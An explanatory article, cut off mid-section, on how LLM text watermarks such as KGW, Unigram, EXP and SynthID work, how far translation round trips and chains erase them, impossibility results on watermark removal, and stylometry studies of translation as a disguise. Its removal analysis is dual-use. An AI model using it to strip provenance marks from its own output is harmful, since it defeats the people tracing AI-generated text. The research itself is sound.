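# Machine-translation chains, text watermarks and provenance standards

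## How text watermarks work and what translation does to text

A text watermark is a signal in writing that readers do not notice but a computer program can test for. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes every such scheme as two programs, a generator that adds the mark and a detector that looks for it. The survey calls a scheme robust if the detector still finds the mark after somebody has changed the text. Older schemes altered finished documents, for example by swapping in synonyms or lookalike characters. AI providers now use statistical watermarks, which are added while a large language model generates text. These put a hidden bias in the model's word choices that a detector with the secret key can test for.

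Google was already watermarking its Gemini chatbot's answers in 2024. Anthropic announced in August, in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), that future Claude models would also carry a watermark, and that several other major providers were adding them to comply with the EU AI Act. The European code of practice behind these plans lists translation among the changes a watermark should survive. This is difficult because the watermark is in the words, and translation replaces nearly all of them. It is unclear whether a detector could still find the watermark after one translation, let alone after translation into another language and back or through several languages. This might also depend on the languages and on how the watermarking scheme works.

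### Tokens and chance

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities: token k, with logit l_k, has probability exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens i. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

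Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "grey" or "overcast", but almost certainly not "sugary", and the model uses a random number to choose among the likely words. A watermark works by influencing such choices, so it can't be added where only one continuation makes sense, as with "Barack", where the next token is nearly always "Obama". Researchers use the term entropy for how widely the probability is spread across possible next tokens, and every scheme described below works badly when entropy is low.

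### The green-list watermark

The scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, usually called KGW after the first three authors, is the one that most later work modifies or tests against. In its simplest keyed form it writes each token as follows:

1. Take the token just before the gap, combine it with a secret key, and hash it. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
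2. Use that number to shuffle the vocabulary and split it in two: a green list holding a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then sample as usual.

The next position gets a new green list, because the token before it is different. No word is permanently green.

The watermark changes probabilities more when several words are plausible. With δ = 2, a common setting, if two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If a red word has a probability of 99%, it keeps at least 93% even when every alternative is green, so the model can still write "Obama" after "Barack".

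To check a text, the detector needs the key and the text but not the language model. It recomputes the green list at every position, looks at which token the text actually has there, and counts the green ones. Somebody who wrote without the key will hit the green list about as often as chance predicts. The z-score measures how far the count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

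Here g is the number of green tokens, n is the number of tokens, and γ is the green share expected in unmarked text. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 140 green tokens. Unmarked text would have about 100, so the excess is 40. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07, so z = 40 / 7.07 = 5.66. Chance alone produces a value that high less than once in a hundred million texts.

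Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which for 200 tokens means at least 129 green ones. The expected false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged, is then about 3 in 100,000 for texts without much repetition. A repeated phrase gets the same colours every time, so they recommend counting it once. They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with about 500 continuations of news-like web text, each around 200 tokens long. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average text had 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of texts crossed the threshold. With δ = 1, 76.7% did. The failures were mostly low-entropy text. For example, an ice-hockey report in a fixed template scored 2.40, and a footballer's quotation that the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word scored −1.13.

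The hash can take in more than one preceding token, and the number it uses, called the window or h, matters a good deal for translation. A short window makes the colouring rules easier to learn, since an attacker can collect marked text and tabulate which words tend to follow which. A long window makes the mark easier to damage, because each edit affects more of the text. With h = 5, changing a single token also reshuffles the green lists of the next five, which wipes out evidence there too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues settle on a window of two or three for the plain version of the scheme.

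### Other ways to plant the mark

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, remove the window. Their scheme, Unigram, splits the vocabulary once and uses the same green list for every position of every text. Detection uses the same z-score. Editing a token can now change only that token's colour, whereas in KGW it can also change its neighbour's, and Zhao and colleagues prove that this makes Unigram twice as robust to edits. A fixed list is harder to keep secret, because the favoured words show up in word frequencies if someone collects enough output. Zhao and colleagues think this is harder to exploit in practice than it sounds, and suggest changing the list occasionally. Their guarantee also depends on the number of edits, and they admit that a paraphrase can involve a very large number while keeping the meaning; a translation can involve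 even more.

Key-driven sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and chooses each token using numbers that look random to everyone except the holder of a key. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the idea in 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he calls it the Gumbel softmax scheme, which papers often shorten to "Gumbel". *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) presents the version known as EXP. Its key is a long sequence of random numbers, with one number ξ between 0 and 1 for each vocabulary token at each position. The software picks the token with the smallest value of −log(ξ)/p, where p is the token's probability under the model. If "grey" has probability 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.3 and 0.8, the values are 2.0 and 0.56, so the software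 picks "overcast" even though "grey" was more likely. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still chosen with the probability the model gave it. The detector compares the text with different stretches of the key to find one where the chosen tokens have unusually high numbers. A variant called EXP-edit also tolerates inserted and deleted words. On OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the watermark was still detectable from 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them. Detection was much worse on Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions and so less varied in its wording. The detector found the watermark in only about a quarter of its unedited responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens.

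SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software hashes the key together with the four preceding tokens and uses the result to seed one function per round. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The software then draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The higher score wins each match, and ties are broken at random. In a two-round tournament, "grey" might face "overcast" while a second "grey" faces "windy". If the first function gives "grey" a 0 and the other two words a 1, "overcast" and "windy" advance, and the second function decides between them. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. The detector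 averages a text's scores across all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text should average about a half, and marked text more. As long as each match has exactly two contestants, each token keeps its original probability on average, so readers see no difference in quality.

All of these schemes depend on the exact tokens. Rewording can change the tokens almost arbitrarily while keeping the meaning, and *PASA* (2026), a recent proposal for a meaning-based mark, aims to fix this weakness. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt called SIR. SIR has green and red tokens, much like KGW, but it colours them according to the meaning of the preceding text. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, processes all the text so far. A small trained network then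 converts its output into a value close to +1 or −1 for each token. Replacing an earlier word with a synonym leaves the meaning of the context nearly the same, so the colours of later tokens barely change. In exchange, SIR gives up some certainty about false positives, because a trained network offers no guarantee on kinds of text it has not seen.

SIR still colours individual tokens, though, so a detector that has "house" as green after a given passage cannot directly infer the colour of "maison". SemStamp, which *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) lists among the meaning-based schemes, marks whole sentences instead. It divides the space of possible sentence meanings into regions, uses a secret rule to designate some as valid, and has the model rewrite each sentence until its meaning falls in a valid region. In principle, a faithful rewording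 stays in the same region.

### Signals that are not watermarks

A watermark is one kind of provenance signal, which is anything attached to or embedded in content that shows where it came from. Companies also use signed metadata. When Claude produces an image file, it attaches a short, cryptographically signed note in the C2PA format, an open standard that camera makers also use. The note is hard to forge, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots as ways it can be lost. Free-form text, meaning plain characters with no file around them, has no place to hold such a note, so a paragraph copied out of a chat window carries none even before it is translated.

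A provider could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search that archive to check whether the model wrote a given text. Aaronson saw a privacy problem with this, since answering "did your model write this?" can reveal what other people have been asking it. A match is also weak evidence for text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. If the text has been translated, the search has to match it to an original in another language.

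Some detectors, such as Pangram, don't need a watermark. They look for phrasing typical of AI writing, so they can examine the output of any model. Dathathri and colleagues point out that such detectors do poorly on languages missing from their training data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. The detectors also depend on a gap between human and machine prose that may narrow as models improve. When one of them flags a translated text, the result doesn't show whether a watermark survived.

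### Direct translation, round trips and chains

Papers on this subject use overlapping names for different procedures. A direct translation puts the watermarked text into another language and leaves it there. A round trip translates the text into another language and then back into the original. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this "roundtrip translation", while He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call it "re-translation" in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* A translation chain, or multi-hop translation, passes the text through at least two other languages in a row, whether or not it returns to the first. Any language in the middle of a round trip or chain is a pivot language.

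Here is an invented sentence, "The committee put off its decision until spring", after each of them:

| Procedure | Languages | Text that reaches the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translation | English, French | Le comité a reporté sa décision au printemps. |
| Round trip | English, French, English | The committee postponed its decision to the spring. |
| Chain | English, French, German, English | The committee has moved its decision to the spring. |

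All the versions mean about the same, but they preserve different amounts of the original wording for a token-based detector to use. Treating each word as one token, the direct translation keeps none of the original words, while the round trip keeps five of the eight: "the", "committee", "its", "decision" and "spring". Under Unigram, those five keep their colours. Under KGW with a window of one, a word keeps its colour only if the word before it also survived, which leaves "committee" and "decision" (and possibly "the", depending on how the previous sentence ended). SynthID-Text, with its window of four, needs five original words in a row to recover one intact score, and the sentence no longer contains such a run. Words that have lost their link to the key score at random, like unmarked text, so they dilute the remaining signal but do not count against the watermark.

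The chain happens to preserve the same five words as the round trip, so this example gives no reason to think that a third language does extra damage. Testing whether it does requires experiments on real text. Real round trips are also messier than the invented one. Kuditipudi and colleagues print a passage about American health policy in which "soft on dependency" returns from French as "gentle on addiction", while other stretches come back nearly verbatim.

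He et al. test a procedure in which a user's English question is put to the model in Chinese, the model answers in Chinese, and a translator turns the answer into English. This resembles a round trip because the user starts and ends in English, but the watermarked answer is written in Chinese and translated only once. The results are therefore best compared with those for other direct translations.

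A model that watermarks its output can also watermark a translation, because it chooses every word of the new version. Anthropic confirms that translations by Claude carry Claude's watermark. A positive result on a translated text may come from the translator's watermark, even if a human wrote the original. The result is evidence of a surviving earlier watermark only if the translator added none or used a different key.

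### How to read the detection figures

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as marked. A lower threshold catches more marked texts but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones. To compare schemes without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The other common measure, TPR@1%, is the share of marked texts that score above a threshold set so that 1% of unmarked texts exceed it.

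A detector can have a respectable AUC and still miss most marked texts at a low false positive rate. Mohamed and Gubri took English text generated by the multilingual model Aya-23 8B, marked with X-SIR (an extension of SIR designed to survive translation), and translated it into French. The AUC was 0.791, meaning the detector scored a marked text above an unmarked one about four times in five. But TPR@1% was 0.149, so at a false positive rate of 1% the detector missed about 85 of every 100 marked texts. A similar extension of KGW had almost the same AUC on French, 0.787, but caught nearly twice as many marked texts, with a TPR@1% of 0.280.

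This happens because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including impractical ones that would flag half of all human writing. If we assume for simplicity that marked and unmarked scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a TPR@1% of about 12%, close to what Mohamed and Gubri measured for X-SIR. Even an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR@1% of only about 50%, so the detector would still miss about half of marked texts.

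Even a 1% false positive rate is fairly lax. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays at that rate would wrongly accuse about 100 students. In the 200-token example, 117 green tokens are enough to flag a text at the 1% level. The stricter threshold of z = 4 requires 129, and fewer than one false accusation would be expected among the 10,000 essays. He et al. report detection rates at a 10% false positive rate, which will look better than the same detector's rates at 1%. Kuditipudi et al. instead report median p-values. A median p-value of 0.05 means that the detector catches half of the marked texts at a 5% false positive rate.

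## What theory predicts when watermarked text is translated

Any prediction about a translated watermark depends on how many tokens come through intact, and a simple model can convert that number into a rough detection rate. Suppose each token comes back from a round trip unchanged with probability q, independently of the others. The calculations below use q = 0.55. This value is illustrative, not measured, but it is close to the result for the invented committee sentence, where five of eight words came back.

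### A survival model

If the watermark hashes the h previous tokens, a token keeps its signal only if the whole run of h + 1 tokens survives. The share of the signal left is then

s = q^(h+1)

The other tokens add nothing to the green excess on average, so the expected z-score falls from z to s × z.

The 200-token text with 140 green tokens and a z-score of 5.66 has 40 more green tokens than expected by chance. With a fixed list like Unigram's (h = 0), a round trip leaves 55% of the signal and reduces this excess to 22. With h = 1, it leaves 0.55², or about 30%, and reduces the excess to 12. If a second round trip did the same damage independently of the first, about 9% of the signal would remain with h = 1, an excess of fewer than four tokens.

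The z-scores of individual texts vary around the expected value, sz, with a standard deviation of about 1. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33, so the detection rate is roughly Φ(sz − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

| Case | Signal left (s) | Expected z | Detected at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
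| Before translation | 1 | 5.66 | over 99% |
| Fixed list, one round trip | 0.55 | 3.1 | 78% |
| Window of one, one round trip | 0.30 | 1.7 | 26% |
| Window of one, two round trips | 0.09 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Window of four, one round trip | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2% |

The detection rates in the last two rows are barely above the detector's 1% false-positive rate. At the stricter threshold of z = 4, detection after one round trip would drop to about 19% for the fixed list and about 1% for the window of one.

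*WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) models edited text in nearly the same way. The scheme writes several drafts of each chunk of text and keeps the one whose tokens score highest under the key. Giboulot and Furon argue that every change to the text, including translation, turns some proportion of the token scores into noise. One of their example settings uses nine chunks with fifteen drafts each. At a 1% false positive rate, their formula then gives a detection rate of about 73% if 55% of the scores survive and 22% if 30% do. These figures are close to the ones in the table because the undamaged signal is about as strong (5.2 standard deviations). In this kind of model, the result depends more on the starting strength and the surviving share than on the details of the scheme.

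For a direct translation, q is close to zero. If 5% of tokens passed into French unchanged, mostly names and numbers, even a fixed list would have an expected z of only 0.3. Translating the text back into English would raise the score again, since the second translator recovers many of the original words from the meaning. A watermark that is undetectable in the French version can therefore be partly detectable in the new English one, so the damage doesn't simply grow with the number of translations.

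### How much text would make up for the loss

A longer text gives the detector more evidence. In the running example 70% of tokens are green before translation, against 50% by chance, so the surviving excess is 0.2sn tokens in a text of n tokens. The standard deviation is 0.5√n. Dividing one by the other gives an expected z of 0.4s√n, and setting this equal to 4 gives

n = 100/s²

An untouched text needs 100 tokens. A text with s = 0.3 needs about 1,100, and one with s = 0.09 needs about 12,000, which is longer than most student essays and nearly all chatbot answers. Even at these lengths, a detector with a threshold of 4 would catch only half of the texts. Each further independent round trip multiplies the required length by about 3 for the fixed list and about 11 for the window of one.

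*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan et al., 2024) proves a general version of this for the Gumbel watermark. In its model, each token carries signal with probability ε and is noise otherwise, and a token counts as carrying signal only if its whole hashed window is intact. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n as the text length n grows, no test can do better than guessing. The formula above behaves the same way, since s√n goes to zero if s falls faster than 1/√n. If ε stays constant, enough text makes the watermark detectable, provided that the model's word choices also stay reasonably free.

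They also show that adding up token scores, as most detectors do, isn't always the best way to use weak evidence. Their alternative, Tr-GoF, checks whether the text contains too many high scores at any level, and it sometimes succeeds where a sum fails. This advantage depends on graded scores, like the numbers between 0 and 1 in the Gumbel scheme. Green-list tokens have only two possible scores, so such a test has much less to find.

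In one of their experiments, a standard detector caught 87.8% of watermarked 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B at a 1% false positive rate. The texts were generated at a setting that makes word choice quite predictable. After random synonyms replaced 5% of the tokens, far fewer than a round-trip translation changes, the detector caught 64.7%. Under the survival model, this corresponds to losing roughly 23% of the signal, as if each edit had spoiled about five token scores.

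### Where the model is likely to be wrong

The model assumes that each token survives independently of the others. Real translations often return some stretches nearly verbatim and rewrite others, which helps schemes that hash previous tokens. Suppose 55% of tokens still survive, but a surviving token is followed by another survivor 80% of the time. The share left under a window of one is then 0.44 instead of 0.30, and the detection rate is 56% instead of 26%. With a window of four, the detection rate is about 15% instead of 2%. Changes in word order make detection harder for these schemes, because a word can survive but no longer follow the same words.

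A second round trip probably does less damage to the watermark than the assumption of equal, independent damage implies. Many of the words that survive the first trip are names, numbers and technical terms, which have only one usual translation, so they are likely to survive the second. Translators may also converge on stock wording. Once "put off" has come back as "postponed", the next trip may return "postponed" again. That wouldn't restore the watermark, but it would leave less for later translations to change.

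Suppose that 40% of tokens survive every trip and each of the other 60% survives a given trip with probability 0.25. The first trip leaves 55% of the tokens, as before. The second leaves 44%, compared with 30% if the damage were independent, and the third leaves 41% instead of 17%. Under a fixed list, the detection rate after three trips would be about 49% instead of 8%. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that a long chain must erase a watermark that survived its first round trip.

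However, names and numbers are often low-entropy tokens, so the words most likely to survive may also carry the least signal. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove a bound that weights each surviving token by 1 minus the probability the model gave it. A name with probability 0.99 counts for 0.01, while a word with probability 0.4 counts for 0.6. If the permanent 40% in the example carried half as much signal per token as the rest, a quarter of the original signal would survive in the long run, and the detection rate would settle near 18%.

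A phrase that is stable between English and French may not be stable between English and Japanese, so each new pivot language in a chain could change words that the previous one preserved. The independence assumption may therefore be more accurate for a chain of different languages than for repeated translation through the same one, but the theory gives no estimate of the difference.

### What formal guarantees cover

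Several other schemes, like Unigram, come with proofs that allow a limited amount of editing, counted in substituted, inserted and deleted tokens.

Kuditipudi and colleagues prove their bounds for ITS, a sibling of EXP that chooses tokens by their position in a secretly shuffled vocabulary. If an editor only substitutes tokens, the chance that a random key fits the text as well as the true one is at most about

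2n × exp(−kα²/288)

where n is now the length of the key, k is the length of the text, and α is the average weight of its tokens, with lost tokens counting as roughly zero. This allows an editor to replace most of the text, as long as the remaining tokens carry some signal and there are enough of them. The lengths involved are large, though. With a key of 256 numbers, LLaMA-7B's average weight of 0.59 and 55% of tokens surviving, the formula needs about 30,000 tokens to guarantee a 1% level. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer the bounds as intuition, and their detectors need far less text in practice.

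Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they shift every later token relative to the key. The bound for these edits becomes vacuous once the share of tokens edited reaches the order of 1/log k, where k is the length of the block the detector compares. Translation changes a roughly constant share of a text, whatever its length, so it falls outside the guarantee.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) builds a watermark from a cryptographic tool called a pseudorandom code. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols change, and a pseudorandom code hides that structure from anyone without the key. The watermark replaces the random numbers that normally drive the model's sampling with a codeword, a string of zeros and ones that has the hidden structure, so the generated text is correlated with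 the codeword. The key contains many small sets of positions, and an undamaged codeword has an even number of ones in each set. A damaged codeword passes slightly more than half of these parity checks, compared with about half for a random string.

If a share q of the bits survives and the rest become random, a check on t positions passes with probability 1/2 + q^t/2. This has the same form as the survival model, because every bit in a check has to survive for the check to pass more often than chance. The code is robust because it combines a very large number of weak checks.

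Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark tolerates random substitutions at any constant rate below one half if the text has enough entropy. If the text also has few repeated words, the watermark tolerates random deletions at any constant rate below 1. Both results assume that each position changes independently. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that the deletion result also needs an assumption about the language model that is unrealistic because earlier words strongly influence later ones.

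Their own scheme tolerates a constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions in any pattern. Each token is an index to a position in a hidden codeword, so if an editor deletes one token, the others still point to the right positions. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes these edits as "oblivious", meaning that they can't depend on the secret key. An ordinary translator meets that condition, and the proof doesn't require the edits to be random, so this guarantee is the closest fit to translation. It still requires a large vocabulary and an average entropy per token of at least a constant fraction of the maximum.

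The difficulty is the size of the constant share of edits that a watermark is proved to survive. The model's own preferences already make the text differ from the codeword in many places before anyone edits it. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) explains that the underlying code therefore has to tolerate edits to almost half its symbols, while a basic construction handles only a small constant fraction. The paper closes that gap with a further layer of coding, but the resulting watermark is still proved robust only to some constant share of edits. Golowich and Moitra argue that a constant share is the right goal, using the example of someone who replaces 5% of the words with synonyms.

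A round trip can easily exceed that. Turning "The committee put off its decision until spring" into "The committee postponed its decision to the spring" takes four edits in an eight-word sentence, or 50%. Reordering the original to "Until spring the committee put off its decision" also takes four edits, because moving two words requires two deletions and two insertions. All eight words would still keep their colours under Unigram. A translation can therefore preserve the watermark even when it exceeds a guarantee's edit limit and the proof no longer applies.

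No edit-distance guarantee could cover a typical direct translation, because the translation replaces nearly every token. That many edits could turn a watermarked text into almost any other text of similar length, including one that a human wrote, so a detector that still found the watermark after them would have to flag nearly everything.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove a limit that applies to every watermarking scheme, including those based on meaning. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes. The theorem says that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

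- The person removing the mark can judge whether a changed output is still as good an answer to the prompt.
- That person can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a long series of such changes can reach the whole range of good answers.

The argument assumes that the detector rarely flags unmarked text, which means that most good answers must go unflagged. After enough random changes, the watermarked text is close to a random draw from the good answers and no longer depends on the key, so the detector will probably not flag it. In a test with Llama2-7B, such changes lowered the average z-score of KGW text from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original only slightly.

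The theorem by Zhang and colleagues does not show that translation removes every watermark. The process in their proof can change a text's meaning, so it succeeds even if it produces a different essay that would earn the same grade, while a translator tries to keep the meaning. A scheme could therefore survive every faithful translation and still fail against that process. Such a scheme would be a weak watermark, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't show that one round trip, or any particular chain of translations, is enough to remove a watermark.

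In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. They edited texts for up to 1,000 steps and then asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. If the edits had reached a random good answer, the models would have had to guess. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, although the last few needed stronger models. Against human verdicts, the best automatic judge of quality reached an F1 score (a combined measure of its two kinds of error) of only 77%. On average, the edits removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts that had got worse.

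This is good evidence against treating the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that watermarks are safe. A text can remain recognisable as a version of its original long after the watermark has gone, so passing the tracing test is harder than removing the watermark. The 26% is also an average. Success rates ranged from 0% to 75% across combinations of schemes and edits, and none of the edits was a translation. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that they tested only three schemes and used a small group of reviewers. Their judges were mostly models from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues expected the theorem's assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

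Golowich and Moitra instead aim their guarantees at "honest" or "lazy" users, who edit without much effort to remove the watermark, because a determined person could use an unwatermarked model from the start. Many people who translate a text belong in this group, since they just need it in another language. Their case depends on how much ordinary translation damages the watermark, which the impossibility theorem does not cover.

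### The survival rate that theory cannot supply

The survival model's predictions depend heavily on q. For the 200-token text and a window of one, q = 0.4 gives a detection rate of about 8% after one round trip, q = 0.7 gives 67%, and q = 0.85 gives 96%. The model doesn't determine which value of q is realistic. q must depend on the translator, the language and the kind of text, and after the first trip it also depends on what the earlier translations have changed.

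Researchers could estimate how many runs of h + 1 tokens survive by translating unwatermarked text, translating it back, and counting the runs that return intact. Repeating the count after the second and third round trips would show whether the losses keep compounding or level off. To predict detection rates, they would also need to know how much choice the model had when generating the words that survived.

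## Studies of writing style after repeated translation

Years before AI providers began adding watermarks, researchers translated texts through chains of languages to test whether this hides who wrote them. Their field, stylometry, identifies authors from measurable writing habits, such as how often they use "the" or which letter combinations recur. In a typical study, a program learns from signed samples by a fixed set of candidates, then picks the most likely author of an unsigned text. These experiments are the oldest evidence on whether a second or third language does more damage to an author's style than the first.

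### Translation as a disguise

Caliskan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Translate once, translate twice, translate thrice and attribute*, credit Rao and Rohatgi with the idea of disguising writing style by translating a message into another language and back. In 2000, Rao and Rohatgi showed that writing style could link different pseudonyms on internet newsgroups. They suggested translation as a countermeasure, but only half seriously, because the translation systems of the time would have garbled the message.

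In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) tested whether Google's and Bing's free translators could hide a writer's style. They translated English passages by 12 authors into German, Japanese, or German and then Japanese, and back into English. Their most accurate classifier compared vocabulary and gave extra weight to words with many synonyms, since choosing one of several options reveals more about the writer. It identified the right author 84.5% of the time before translation. With Google, its accuracy was 80.5% after German, 84.8% after Japanese and 75% after both.

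The other two classifiers were a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which learns boundaries between categories. Both used nine measures, such as average sentence length. Their accuracy started at about 65% and fell to between 44% and 59% after Google translated the text through one language. Adding a second language generally lowered accuracy no more than Japanese alone did, except with Bing. The paper also summarises the drops as 10–30% after one language and 30–60% after two, which is hard to reconcile with the Google figures.

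Caliskan and Greenstadt used the same collection, which they count as 13 authors, with 126 texts of about 500 words each. Their SVM used a richer set of features, including letter pairs and triples, whole words and 512 function words (words like "and" that carry grammar more than meaning). It correctly attributed 97.6% of the original texts and an average of 91.5% of the translated ones, compared with 7.7% for random guessing. This result became a standard argument that translation is a poor disguise, but the average covers six sets of translations. Accuracy averaged 96% for the sets that passed through one language and 83% for those that passed through two, so the second language did matter in this study.

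The figures may also overstate how well the classifier recognizes style. Caliskan and Greenstadt trained it on the writers' original English texts and tested it on translations from the same collection. If the training data included the original of a test text, the classifier could have matched the two by subject matter as well as style. That would explain how one translated set reached 100%, higher than the untranslated texts.

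Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2014), in *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing*, tested much longer chains, with up to nine intermediate languages drawn at random from the 64 that Google then offered. They used Yelp reviews, which averaged 149 words. For each of 40 authors, a program tried to match five anonymous reviews to the right person among 1,000 candidates, each represented by 95 signed reviews. It compared letter triples and pairs of parts of speech using chi-squared distance, a measure of how much two sets of frequencies differ. Before translation, the program ranked the right author first 77.5% of the time. This fell to 42.5% after four languages, 31% after seven and 25% after nine.

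The rate fell by 35 percentage points over the first four languages but only 17.5 over the next five. Even after nine, the program did 250 times better than chance. A single rewrite by a stranger paid about 12 cents was more effective, cutting the rate to 10%. Readers rated the rewrites 4.29 out of 5 for readability and faithfulness, compared with 2.85 for the nine-language translations.

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, compare seven studies of this kind and find the evidence on the effect of extra translations inconclusive. In Day and colleagues' study, nearly all the drop in accuracy came from the first round trip, which reduced it from 54% to 6% through Spanish and to 10% through Chinese. After three round trips, it was 7% and 11%. Mack and colleagues found much the same pattern.

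This looks like the levelling-off that theory allows for when some words survive every translation. However, a classifier that is right 6% of the time can't get much worse, which may be the only reason its accuracy levelled off. Day and colleagues also repeated the same language, whereas Almishari and colleagues added a new one at each step, which may alter the text more. Choosing languages at random also makes the text more likely, with each step, to pass through one the translator handles badly.

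### Neural translation

Nearly all of these studies used statistical translation, which builds sentences from phrases found in existing translations. Google switched to neural networks in 2016, and the effect this would have on an author's style wasn't obvious. A better translator might return text closer to the original, or it might paraphrase more freely.

Gröndahl and Asokan describe an early test in which Shetty and colleagues ran text through several chains of two to five translations, using Google's neural system. The most any chain lowered a classifier's F1 score was from 90% to 81%. Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that Google's upgrade to the neural system may explain why the chains worked so poorly.

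Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, were more positive about back-translation. They compared neural back-translation with two programs built to disguise authors, using Reuters news stories and a collection of volunteers' formal writing, with five or ten candidate authors at a time. They used a strong classifier designed to work across topics, because earlier evaluations had often used weak ones, which made disguises look better than they were. They also checked whether readers could still get the same answers from the text, and whether the disguise made the classifier confidently attribute it to somebody else. They found back-translation "surprisingly competitive" with the other programs on all three counts, though this doesn't mean that most authors escaped identification.

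Changing a few words can be enough to mislead a classifier. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) gives an example in which an SVM using only function words chose among 17 candidates. For a passage about Google's market share, it correctly ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18. After neural machine translation into German and back, which altered only a handful of words, the true author dropped to third. However, the author's initial lead was narrow, and this is only one passage.

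A better test comes from Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, who repeated the work of Brennan and colleagues with new writers. In 2019, 21 people each supplied about 7,000 words of earlier writing and then wrote a short essay describing their neighbourhood. Because everyone wrote on the same set topic, a classifier couldn't rely on an author's favourite subjects. Wang and colleagues ran the essays through Google's neural system by the same routes as the 2012 study. Their SVM used 552 features and had this accuracy:

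| Candidates | Chance | Untranslated | Through German | Through Japanese | Through both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 48.9% | 38.9% | 34.8% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 36.6% | 26.5% | 23.6% | 28.9% |
| 20 | 5% | 30.2% | 22.6% | 19.6% | 23.6% |

Translation helped to hide the authors, but the classifier still beat chance by a wide margin. Two languages hid them no better than one, and accuracy was slightly higher after both. With only 21 essays, each accounts for almost five percentage points, so that gap is too small to show that the second language restored any of the authors' style. The small sample also makes the overall effect less certain than the paper's significance tests imply, since they rest on 1,000 reshuffled groups of the same few writers.

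Style survives because translation can leave a writer's wording and spelling intact. The sentence "It is a really perfect place to live" was unchanged after translation into Japanese and back. One writer's misspelling, "optomistic", also survived, and it is a good clue to the writer's identity.

Neural round trips can also hide traits that a group of writers share. The 2021 paper *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation* tested this with off-the-shelf models and found that back-translation lowered the risk of profiling and did better overall than the style-transfer models it was compared with. However, back-translation can't remove information that is part of the meaning, so a text containing "me and my husband" will still mention the writer's husband after translation.

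### Language models as translators

More recent work uses language models to translate texts through longer chains. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) put 600 BBC News articles through 12 round trips in each of 17 configurations, which varied the pivot language, the model and the layout of the chain.

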